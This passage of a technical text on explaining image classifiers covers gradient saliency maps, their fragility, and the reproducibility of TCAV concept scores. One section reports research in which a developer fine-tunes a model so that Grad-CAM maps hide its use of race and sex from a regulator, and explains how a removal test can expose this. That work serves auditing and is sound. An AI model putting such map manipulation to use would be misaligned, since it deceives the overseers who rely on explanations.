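The gradient turns by at most $\beta C$ times the distance along the surface, where $C$ depends on the weights. Softplus approaches ReLU as $\beta$ goes to infinity, so the theorem gives no bound for ReLU networks.

### Smoothing the explanation

The theorem suggests a remedy, which is to keep the original network for predictions and compute the map from a copy that uses softplus with a small $\beta$. In the toy function, this has the following effect:

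| Function in the unit | Slope in $x_1$ at 0.99 | Slope in $x_1$ at 1.01 | Output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.502 | 0.498 | 1.19 |

Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of about 1 recovered the original maps of manipulated images and made attacks aimed at the smoothed maps much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes instead of one.

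As the last column shows, the copy with $\beta = 1$ computes a different function, and at (2, 1) it gives $x_1$ a slope of 0.27 although the true slope is 0. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps at small $\beta$ look more like those from guided backpropagation and the positive relevance rules, which barely distinguish between classes. Anyone using the copy should therefore check that it makes the same predictions as the original network and that its maps for two classes still differ.

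Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in an Inception network with softplus, and max-pooling with a smooth approximation. Infidelity fell considerably, so the maps predicted changes in output better. But these were changes in the smoothed network's output, so the improvement helps only someone who uses that network.

### Shifting the input

Some changes to a network leave every prediction exactly the same. Suppose a network expects grey values from 0 to 1, but the images come with values from −1 to 0. Adding a constant $m$ to the input requires only new biases in the first layer:

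$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

All later activations and the gradient stay the same, but gradient times input changes. With a weight of 2, a pixel of brightness 0.8 has an attribution of 1.6. On the other scale, the same pixel has a value of −0.2 and an attribution of −0.4.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this on a network for handwritten digits. The raw gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps on both scales. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the same map, because the baseline shifted with the scale, from 0 on one to −1 on the other. SmoothGrad's maps changed only when those of the method it was averaging did.

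They then added a chequerboard to every image and corrected the biases to match. The chequerboard appeared in the maps from integrated gradients with every baseline they tried. Adding it to the baseline too would have avoided this, because the baseline's distance from the input and the gradients between them would have stayed the same, and so would the attributions. The safest baseline is therefore a real image that goes through the same preprocessing as the input.

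The raw gradient passes this test but depends on the input's units. If a model takes income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the gradient with respect to income becomes 1,000 times larger, while the integrated gradients attribution does not change.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The choice of output creates a similar problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $f_i(x)$. The softmax then gives

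$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=p_i(x)$$

The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any function, the map of a logit can show anything at all. For example, take a classifier with two inputs and two classes, and add $g = -2x_1+5x_2$:

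| | Original | With $g$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "cat" | $2x_1$ | $5x_2$ |
| Logit for "dog" | $x_2$ | $-2x_1+6x_2$ |
| Probability of "cat" at (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the "cat" logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of "cat" minus "dog" | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of "cat" at (1, 1) | (0.54, −0.27) | (0.54, −0.27) |

Integrated gradients has the same problem, because it is linear and so adds the attributions of $g$. The problem can also arise without tampering, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could therefore produce models with the same output probabilities but very different logit gradients.

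The last two rows of the table show two ways around this. In a difference between logits, $g$ cancels. It also cancels in the gradient of a log-probability,

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\,\nabla f_j$$

because the probabilities add up to 1, so the second term subtracts exactly one $\nabla g$. The difference is the better choice for asking why the network preferred one class to another, and the log-probability for comparing a class with all the others at once.

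The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the network becomes confident. With two classes, it equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $1-p_i$, a factor of only 0.001 when the probability is 0.999. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can then dominate the map. They also show that a tiny wave in the loss, which is the negative log-probability, can change its gradient greatly. For example, a wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

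Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients at all. This seems too strict for ordinary networks, whose logit maps often contain useful information. A simple precaution is to compute maps for both the class's logit and the difference between it and another class's logit. Anything that appears only in the first map may have nothing to do with the choice between those two classes. The same precaution applies to TCAV, which also starts from a logit, and to removal tests that record a logit instead of a probability.

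### Models trained to look innocent

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer leaves the bias in place and trains the model a little further to keep its predictions correct while hiding the two features from its maps. A regulator who sees only the final model would find it accurate and see no sign of the bias in its maps.

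Heo and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks so that Grad-CAM highlighted the border of the image. By their own threshold, this worked on 82 to 97 per cent of 10,000 images, depending on the network, while accuracy fell by at most about 2 percentage points. They could also swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" on about 95 per cent of test images for VGG19, but on almost none for DenseNet121. Training a network to distort the maps from one explanation method often distorted those from other methods too.

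Adding the same function to every logit can manipulate a logit-based heatmap without any loss of accuracy. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered VGG19 whose logit-based heatmaps kept highlighting the upper left corner, while its probability-based heatmaps did not change. Comparing the two kinds of heatmap reveals the manipulation.

A removal test by Heo and colleagues revealed manipulation, although they think it would be hard to detect because adding noise to the weights didn't reveal it. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original DenseNet121's map, performance fell almost equally in the original and manipulated networks, so both still relied on the same evidence. When they used the manipulated network's own map, performance fell less than with a random order. An auditor can make this last comparison without the original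 model. Unmanipulated maps sometimes fail removal tests too, so a bad result doesn't prove manipulation, but it is a reason not to accept the map. For a feature such as race, an auditor can simply change its value and record the output.

Passing the weight randomisation test doesn't mean a method is hard to manipulate, because Grad-CAM passes it and was still easy to fool. SmoothGrad was harder to fool. Producing a convincing false SmoothGrad map on VGG19 lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) by around 10 per cent, which a buyer would probably notice.

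### Training for steadier maps

Adversarial training makes the network itself less sensitive to small changes in its input. For each training image, the developer searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) names Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, as the link between stable predictions and stable maps.

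In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with a smoothing block, which blurs the feature maps after an early layer and adds the result to the unblurred maps. The table gives their results for raw gradient maps. ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
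| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Output stability, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output stability, ImageNette (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD, ImageNette (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to noise in the image, and adding a smoothing block reduced the sensitivity further. Output stability, measured as the change in the map divided by the change in the logits, got worse, and the smoothing block only partly reversed this. The measure may overstate the problem, because the ratio can rise even when the map is steadier. If the map changes half as much as before but the logits change only a third as much, the ratio rises by half.

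A more serious problem is that the full method lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and almost 30 on ImageNette. When Srinivas and Fleuret instead penalised large gradients during training, accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, fell only from 78.0 to 76.6 per cent, and the maps became better at identifying unimportant pixels.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in the classification was 2.02 with ordinary training, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing added. The students trusted the less accurate models more. Cleaner maps are easier to read, but they can make people trust a model too much.

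Neither kind of training helps explain a model that is already in use, because each produces a new model. Such training also doesn't protect against a dishonest developer, since Heo and colleagues manipulated an adversarially trained network.

### Whether the map or the model is unstable

Elangovan and Ting argue that stability is a property of a model and an explanation method together. They compare calling a model's explanations stable without naming the method to calling a result significant without naming the statistical test. They want papers to report results from at least two methods and regulators to specify the method before approving a medical device.

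Their chest X-ray results support the main point. For COVID-19 images, the overlap between InceptionV3's maps before and after fine-tuning was 0.72 with LayerCAM but only 0.40 with Grad-CAM++. However, they say the ranking of the three networks completely reversed, when only the top two swapped places and ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. They also recommend DenseNet201 because its overall scores with the two methods were almost equal. But each score compares a method's maps with its own earlier maps, so similar scores don't show that the two methods agree about any image.

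Fine-tuning also changes the model. Elangovan and Ting used only images that the networks classified correctly both times, but a network can give the same answer based on different evidence. Some of the change in the maps may therefore accurately reflect a change in the model.

Ghorbani and colleagues similarly argue that, in their own attacks, the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the two maps differ because the network is fragile. The toy function's gradients at 0.99 and 1.01 are likewise both correct.

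This defends the gradient as a measurement, but a single map still doesn't answer most users' questions well. A doctor wants to know which part of a scan led to the diagnosis. If the maps for two scans that look the same highlight different regions, the doctor can't rely on either map, even if both are accurate. The defence also doesn't apply to the cases with shifted inputs and logits. The models in those cases make identical predictions for every image, so differences between their maps can't come from differences in how they classify.

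A useless method can also be stable. An edge detector gives stable maps for any model, and guided backpropagation maps barely changed when an attack changed VGG-16's answer. Nielsen and colleagues therefore also want the map to change clearly when an attack changes the decision. A tester can check both properties by adding noise that doesn't change the prediction, then making an equally small change that does, and comparing how much the map changes each time.

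## Measuring a concept's influence with TCAV

A TCAV score is the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which the class's logit rises as a layer's activations move towards a concept, such as stripes. The score depends on the user's example images of the concept as well as on the network.

### From example images to a score

The user first collects images that show the concept, along with a comparison set, usually of random images. The images don't have to come from the network's training data, and the network doesn't need a class for the concept. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 pictures from an image search engine. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 60 per concept, based on tests of different numbers on three ImageNet networks.

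The user then picks a layer and runs both sets through the network up to that layer, which turns each image into a list of activations. A linear classifier learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. In a layer with two units, this boundary would be a straight line. The CAV is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the concept's side.

Next come the images of the class. For each image $x$, backpropagation from the logit to the layer gives a gradient, and multiplying it by the CAV $v$ gives the concept sensitivity:

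$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g\big(h(x)+\epsilon v\big)-g\big(h(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla g\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v$$

As before, $h$ computes the layer's activations and $g$ computes the logit from them. The sensitivity is positive if the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees. The TCAV score is the share of positive sensitivities among the class's images $X_k$:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

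Suppose a layer has two units, with average activations of (4, 5) for striped images and (1, 1) for random ones. The simplest way to find a CAV is to subtract one average from the other, which gives (3, 4), and divide by the length, 5. The CAV is then (0.6, 0.8). Five photographs of zebras might give these results:

| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
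| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.7 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. The third photograph counts as much as the fourth, although its sensitivity is only a tenth as large. A small change in the CAV can therefore alter the score. With a CAV of (0.8, 0.6), only 16 degrees away, the third sensitivity becomes −0.2 and the score falls to 0.6.

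A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept nearly always raises the logit, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. A score of 0 is ambiguous. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the formula gives 0 both when every sensitivity is negative and when every sensitivity is exactly zero.

### Testing the score against 0.5

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even random ones. A CAV from two random sets gives a score of 0.5 on average, because swapping the sets reverses the CAV and the sign of every sensitivity. In the example, the reversed CAV would score 0.2 instead of 0.8.

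Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept images and new comparison images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5:

$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{s/\sqrt{R}}$$

where $\bar T$ is the average score over $R$ runs and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. They also halve the threshold for significance because they count two hypotheses, an adjustment known as the Bonferroni correction. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test correctly rejected it.

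A TCAV score can be significantly different from 0.5 even when the difference is tiny. If the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.1, $t$ is 0.6 after 10 runs but 4.5 after 500, well above the usual threshold of about 2. The score itself therefore matters more than whether it passes the test. The test also can't detect badly chosen concept images, because every run uses the same ones.

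Li's textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* describes a version that needs less computation, with at least 10 comparison sets. It compares the concept's scores with those of an equal number of random CAVs instead of with the fixed value 0.5, so it also accounts for variation among random CAVs. Li uses a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts tested, which is safer for someone who tries many concepts and reports the ones that pass.

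### Comparing related concepts

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. If dotted images have average activations of (4, 2) in the example layer, their difference from the random images is (3, 1), which is only 35 degrees from the striped CAV. "Dotted" then gets a score of 0.6 on the same five zebras. Both CAVs include whatever distinguishes textured images from random photographs.

Relative TCAV removes this common part by training the classifier on one concept against the other. The difference between the striped and dotted averages is (0, 3), so the relative CAV is (0, 1) and the sensitivities are 0, 1, 1, 1 and −0.5. For three of the five zebras, the logit rises as the activations move from dotted towards striped. With more than two concepts, each concept's comparison set contains the examples of all the others.

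A relative score doesn't show whether either concept matters by itself. If dots and stripes both lowered the logit, but dots lowered it more, moving from dots to stripes would still raise it.

### Concepts that a layer encodes but the output ignores

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a layer encodes the concept, which the accuracy of the linear classifier shows, from whether the prediction uses it, which the sensitivities show. If the gradient in the example were (0.8, −0.6) for every image, the sensitivity to stripes would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The classifier could still recognise stripes perfectly from this layer, but a small move towards stripes would not change the logit.

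The classifier's accuracy has to be measured on new images, because a layer usually has far more units than there are training examples, and a linear classifier can then separate the training images almost regardless of what they show. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts on a ResNet-50, with 50 concept images and 50 others for each. All 148 fitted their training images perfectly, but their average accuracy on new images was 81 per cent. Even good accuracy on new images doesn't prove that a CAV represents the concept alone. Classifiers trained without any images of the concept, using only images that the first classifiers had misclassified as showing it, reached 74 per cent.

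The choice of layer affects both questions. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could detect colours well in every layer, while their accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers. This might suggest using the last layer before the logits, but the score is least informative there. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, proved that if only a weighted sum follows the layer, the sensitivity is the same for every input:

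$$g(a)=w\cdot a+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad S(x)=w\cdot v$$

The score can then only be 0 or 1. This happens after the last feature maps of common networks such as ResNet, Inception and DenseNet. If every zebra in the example had the gradient (2, 1), every sensitivity would be 2 and the score would be 1.

Aslam and colleagues use this result to save time, since one multiplication of two vectors replaces a backward pass for every image. They also use the score from this layer to estimate the scores for the layers just before it. Up to four layers back, the average difference between the estimated and actual scores was mostly below 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell whether a strong influence is positive or negative, but too rough to rank concepts whose scores are close.

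A better choice is a layer where the classifier can detect the concept and at least one non-linear step remains before the logit. Trying several such layers is also worthwhile. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the concept "dog", most layers gave similar results, but several late ones showed no clear effect on the dog classes.

### Why a classifier's normal can miss the concept

The original TCAV software uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, logistic regression is the prominent choice in the official code. Both methods find the direction that best separates the two sets, which may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears.

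Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first of two units, and both units also contain the same random amount $n$, perhaps from the image's brightness. The activations are $(1+n,\,n)$ with the concept and $(n,\,n)$ without it, so the concept moves them along (1, 0). Because $n$ varies, a classifier can detect the concept more reliably by subtracting the second unit from the first, which cancels $n$, than by using the first unit alone. Its normal, the CAV, is therefore (0.71, −0.71). If the logit is the negative of the second unit, its gradient is (0, −1) and the concept has no effect on the logit. The CAV still gives a sensitivity of 0.71 for every image and a score of 1.

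In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call such unrelated signals distractors. Their alternative, PatternCAV, is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, the method that gave (0.6, 0.8) above. In the example with $n$, it gives (1, 0), because $n$ has the same average in both sets. To test it, they added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, so they could measure the true direction. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16, PatternCAV was closer to that direction than the SVM's CAV, although the SVM separated the two sets better. A classifier is therefore better for detecting a concept, and PatternCAV is better for measuring its influence.

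They also compared TCAV scores on drawings of birds in which a single part, such as the wing or the beak, determined the class. The networks had to use that part, so its score should be far from 0.5. PatternCAV reached the maximum distance from 0.5 on all three networks, while the classifiers did so on only one. The measure is lenient because it treats a score of 0, which has the wrong sign, the same as a score of 1. Every method reached the maximum distance on the third network, a ResNet-18, but this may mean little because the last convolutional layer of a ResNet can only give scores of 0 or 1.

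FastCAV subtracts the average of all the images, instead of the average of the comparison images, from the concept's average. With $n_c$ concept images and $n_r$ comparison images, whose averages are $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$, this gives

$$\mu_c-\frac{n_c\,\mu_c+n_r\,\mu_r}{n_c+n_r}=\frac{n_r}{n_c+n_r}\,(\mu_c-\mu_r)$$

FastCAV's vector always has the same direction as PatternCAV's, so the two methods give the same TCAV score. Schmalwasser and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 between FastCAV's vectors and the SVM's, depending on the network. These values correspond to angles of about 26 to 36 degrees, so scores for borderline concepts may well differ. Computing one CAV for a ResNet-50 took 1.1 seconds with FastCAV and 135 seconds with the SVM, or about 9 minutes and 19 hours for 500 runs. FastCAV's vectors also varied less between comparison sets than the SVM's.

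The difference of averages is therefore a good default for TCAV, but it still includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets, such as the grass in photographs of horses.

### Concepts that no straight line separates

A network can separate its classes well without separating a concept that spans several of them. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with four animals. Suppose the activations for tigers lie near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. Subtracting the plain animals' average activation from the striped animals' average doesn't work either, because both averages are (0, 0).

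Crabbé and van der Schaar replace TCAV's linear classifier with a kernel SVM, which classifies an input by how similar its activations are to those of the examples. The activations it assigns to the concept form a region, which can consist of separate clusters. Their score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region. They compared TCAR scores with the share of each class that actually showed the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

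This comparison favours TCAR because TCAR measures whether the concept is present, whereas TCAV measures how the output responds to it. If a network represented the stripes of every zebra but didn't use them to recognise zebras, a TCAR score of 1 would be correct, but a high TCAV score would be wrong.

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the gradient and drop the straight line. They fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the concept and differentiate both models. If $c$ is the concept's value as a function of the layer's activations, then

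$$CG(x)=\frac{\nabla c\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla c\|^2}$$

For the four animals, $c=a_1a_2$ is positive for the striped ones and negative for the plain ones. Its gradient is $(a_2,a_1)$, so the direction of "more striped" is (1, 1) at a tiger and (−1, −1) at a zebra. If the zebra logit is $-a_1-a_2$, its gradient is (−1, −1), and the formula gives 2/2 = 1 at a zebra, meaning that the logit rises by 1 per unit increase in the concept. At a tiger, the formula gives −1.

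When the concept is a linear function of the activations, Concept Gradient has the same sign as the concept sensitivity, so both give the same share of positive values. They differ only in size, because Concept Gradient measures the change in the model's output per unit of the concept, while the sensitivity measures it per unit of distance in the layer's activation space.

Bai and colleagues compared how many of the relevant concepts, as labelled by humans, each method ranked in its top 30. Concept Gradient did 6 per cent better when each method used its best layer, and 30 per cent better on average over all layers, so it helps most when the user hasn't found a good layer for the CAV. But the fine-tuned copy can learn to detect a concept from information that the original network discards, and the human labels don't show what the network used. An ordinary CAV is enough for a concept that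 a linear classifier detects well on new images.

### Experiments with a known answer

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts they tried. This fits earlier computer-generated pictures of what the network associates with dumbbells, which showed an arm holding the weight. "Female" was highly relevant to aprons, although neither network had been trained to recognise gender. These results are plausible, but nobody knew beforehand which concepts the networks actually relied on.

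For a stricter test, they built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. They trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, the caption always named the object. At 30 per cent noise, a random word replaced the correct caption in 30 per cent of the images. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on images without captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high must have learned to use the image.

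They made one CAV from each class's images and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, reliance on the image grew with the noise, and so did the image's TCAV score. This is good evidence for TCAV, but it covers only a few networks and two very distinct concepts. The accuracy test is also indirect, because a network that can classify images accurately without captions may still respond to captions when they are present.

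Kim and colleagues then asked 50 online workers to answer the same question from saliency maps. Each worker saw maps from one network, trained with either no noise or 100 per cent noise. The six tasks covered every combination of the three classes and two saliency methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network.

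The workers identified the more important concept from the maps only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence that people can't reliably tell from such maps which of two concepts matters more. However, the workers didn't see TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show whether people interpret those correctly.

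Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested a CAV for "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, expecting it to matter mainly for the dog breeds. The scores were about 0.7 for the breeds and mostly near 0.5 for the other classes. Like Pahde and colleagues, they counted positive sensitivities over images of the concept instead of images of each class, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues. The test supports TCAV, but it shows that a concept that should clearly matter may score well below 1.

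TCAV did less well in a recent medical test. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 16 networks, each to detect one of four skin features, such as pigmentation. They paired the training images so that they differed in that feature but hardly in the other features on a melanoma checklist, so TCAV should have ranked the trained feature first. Their own implementation of TCAV did so reliably for 11 of the 16 networks, but for none of the four vision transformers. With its default settings, the implementation in Captum, a software library for explanations, failed on all three networks they tried.

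In Captum, 95.8 per cent of scores were exactly 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to using last layers followed only by averaging and a weighted sum. This explanation fits Captum's result better than it fits the failures on transformers, which have a different structure.

They also applied TCAV to a network trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. Its largest TCAV effect was 83 per cent as large as the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, although the shuffled labels contained no information about melanoma. A network with a nearly constant output can get extreme scores because the TCAV score does not depend on the size of the sensitivities. Reporting their average size next to the score would help reveal such cases.

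### The retinopathy model

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The network grades photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). The concepts were signs that doctors use to determine the grade, such as tiny aneurysms and scars from laser treatment.

For level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use at that level and low for a sign they don't use. For level 1, the score was also relatively high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and the medical expert whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less importance at level 1.

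The score is a useful clue but doesn't explain the error. A positive sensitivity means the aneurysms raise the level 1 logit, which by itself makes the correct grade more likely. Computing the concept sensitivity of the difference between the level 2 and level 1 logits would show whether the aneurysms shift the prediction towards the wrong grade.

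## Getting a TCAV score that repeats

Two people can run TCAV on the same model with the same concept images and get different scores. Wenkmann and Garreau give an example where the score is 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. One person would report that the concept favours the class, and the other that it has no consistent effect. The scores differ because each run draws its comparison images at random, and the CAV depends on them.

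In the zebra example, the striped images had average activations of (4, 5) and the random images (1, 1), which gave a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). If a second run draws random images with average activations of (0, 2), the difference becomes (4, 3) and the CAV becomes (0.8, 0.6). This is the same change in direction that lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.6 by changing the third photograph's sensitivity from 0.2 to −0.2.

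TCAV scores can vary much more between runs at late layers. Aslam and colleagues ran TCAV 30 times to test how neckties affect the class "not blond" in an Inception v3 network, using a linear SVM to find the CAV. At the last convolutional block, the scores averaged 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Since scores at this block can only be 0 or 1, 16 runs must have given a score of 1 and 14 a score of 0. When they found the CAV by subtracting average activations instead of training an SVM, all 30 runs gave a score of 1.

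### More comparison examples for a steadier CAV

For a CAV computed as a difference of averages, the effect of the number of comparison examples $N$ follows from basic statistics. If the concept images stay the same, the total variance of the difference, before scaling it to length 1, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \sigma_j^2$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of unit $j$ among random images. Ten times as many comparison images give a tenth of the variance. Suppose both units in the zebra example have a standard deviation of 5. The average of 25 random images then has a standard deviation of 1 in each unit, so drawing (0, 2) instead of (1, 1) is nothing unusual. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation would be 0.1.

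Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance also falls as $1/N$ for logistic regression under a few conditions, most importantly that the CAV converges to a fixed direction as $N$ grows and that the random examples surround the concept's average on all sides. The variance of each input's concept sensitivity then falls at the same rate.

They tested this with 10 to 300 comparison examples on image classifiers, a model that predicts income from tables, language models, and models that combine images and text. They report that the CAV's variance fell roughly as $1/N$ throughout, but their fitted curves differ greatly between methods. At one layer of a ResNet-50, going from 10 to 300 comparison images reduced the variance from 0.73 to 0.03 for the difference of averages and from 0.87 to 0.13 for logistic regression, but only from 0.79 to 0.50 for the SVM.

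### Inputs with a sensitivity near zero

A steadier CAV doesn't always give a steadier score, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. If the activations are normally distributed and vary independently, the third photograph gets the wrong sign in about 24 per cent of runs with 25 comparison images, 8 per cent with 100, and 0.2 per cent with 400.

Suppose another photograph has the gradient (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to the CAV (0.6, 0.8). Its true sensitivity is zero, so random variation in the CAV makes it positive in half of the runs and negative in the other half. More comparison images bring the sensitivity closer to zero, but both signs remain equally likely. If one photograph in five is like this, it alone gives the score a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever the number of comparison images.

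Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points, and use them to explain why the variance of the score fell and then levelled off in many of their experiments. Strictly, the explanation holds only for inputs whose sensitivity is exactly zero, because any other input gets the right sign once the CAV is precise enough. The levelling off may therefore be temporary, even if it lasts a long time.

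The variation in the score also depends on how the CAV is computed. The table gives the standard deviation that would remain in the score with unlimited comparison examples, calculated from the fitted curves.

| Layer | SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, earlier layer | 0.055 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50, later layer | 0.073 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| BERT, earlier layer | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.016 |
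| BERT, later layer | 0.192 | 0.150 | below 0.001 |

These values are rough because the curves cover only 10 to 300 examples, but they suggest that much of the remaining instability comes from the classifier rather than borderline inputs. The income model is a partial exception, since a standard deviation of about 0.14 remained at its input layer even with the difference of averages.

Aslam and colleagues also found that the difference of averages gave a smaller average standard deviation than the SVM, in 11 of 13 combinations of model and dataset. For melanoma on a ResNet-50, for example, it was 0.111 with the difference of averages and 0.268 with the SVM.

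But a score that repeats well can still be wrong. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50's scores agreed less between layers when the direction came from the difference of averages than when it came from the SVM. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the SVM finds the better direction there, although agreement between layers doesn't prove that either.

### Averaging several runs

Kim and colleagues already recommended many runs, and the average of $s$ independent runs has a variance of

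$$\text{Var}(\bar T)=\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{s}$$

Averaging over many runs also works for borderline inputs. A photograph with a sensitivity of zero contributes 0 or 1 to a single run, but close to 0.5 to the average of many. The runs have to be independent, so each needs its own comparison images. If all the runs draw from the same small pool, the average can look steady but still change with a different pool.

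Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 comparison images among different numbers of runs and found that the average score varied less when there were more runs. For a TCAV score, they therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of comparison examples each. Doubling the number of runs multiplied the computing time by about 1.5 in their experiments. For someone who needs the CAV itself, for example to steer a model's behaviour or remove a bias, they recommend using the difference of averages with as many comparison examples as possible.

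### A smooth vote

Schnoor and colleagues change the score instead. In standard TCAV, each input casts a vote of 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 if it isn't. Their α-TCAV uses a smooth function:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}\Phi\big(\alpha\,S(x)\big)$$

$\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. It rises from 0 for very negative $u$ to 1 for large $u$, and equals 0.5 at zero. With $\alpha = 2$, the third photograph's vote falls from 0.66 to 0.34 when the CAV turns, instead of from 1 to 0, so the score moves only from 0.71 to 0.65. A very large $\alpha$ gives standard TCAV again. A very small $\alpha$ makes every vote 0.5, so the score repeats perfectly but is useless because it no longer depends on the concept.

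A fixed $\alpha$ has the drawback that it depends on the scale of the logit. If a model's logits were twice as large, all the sensitivities would double and the votes would become more extreme. For whole classes, Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation $\tau(x)$, which measures how much it varies with the random choice of examples:

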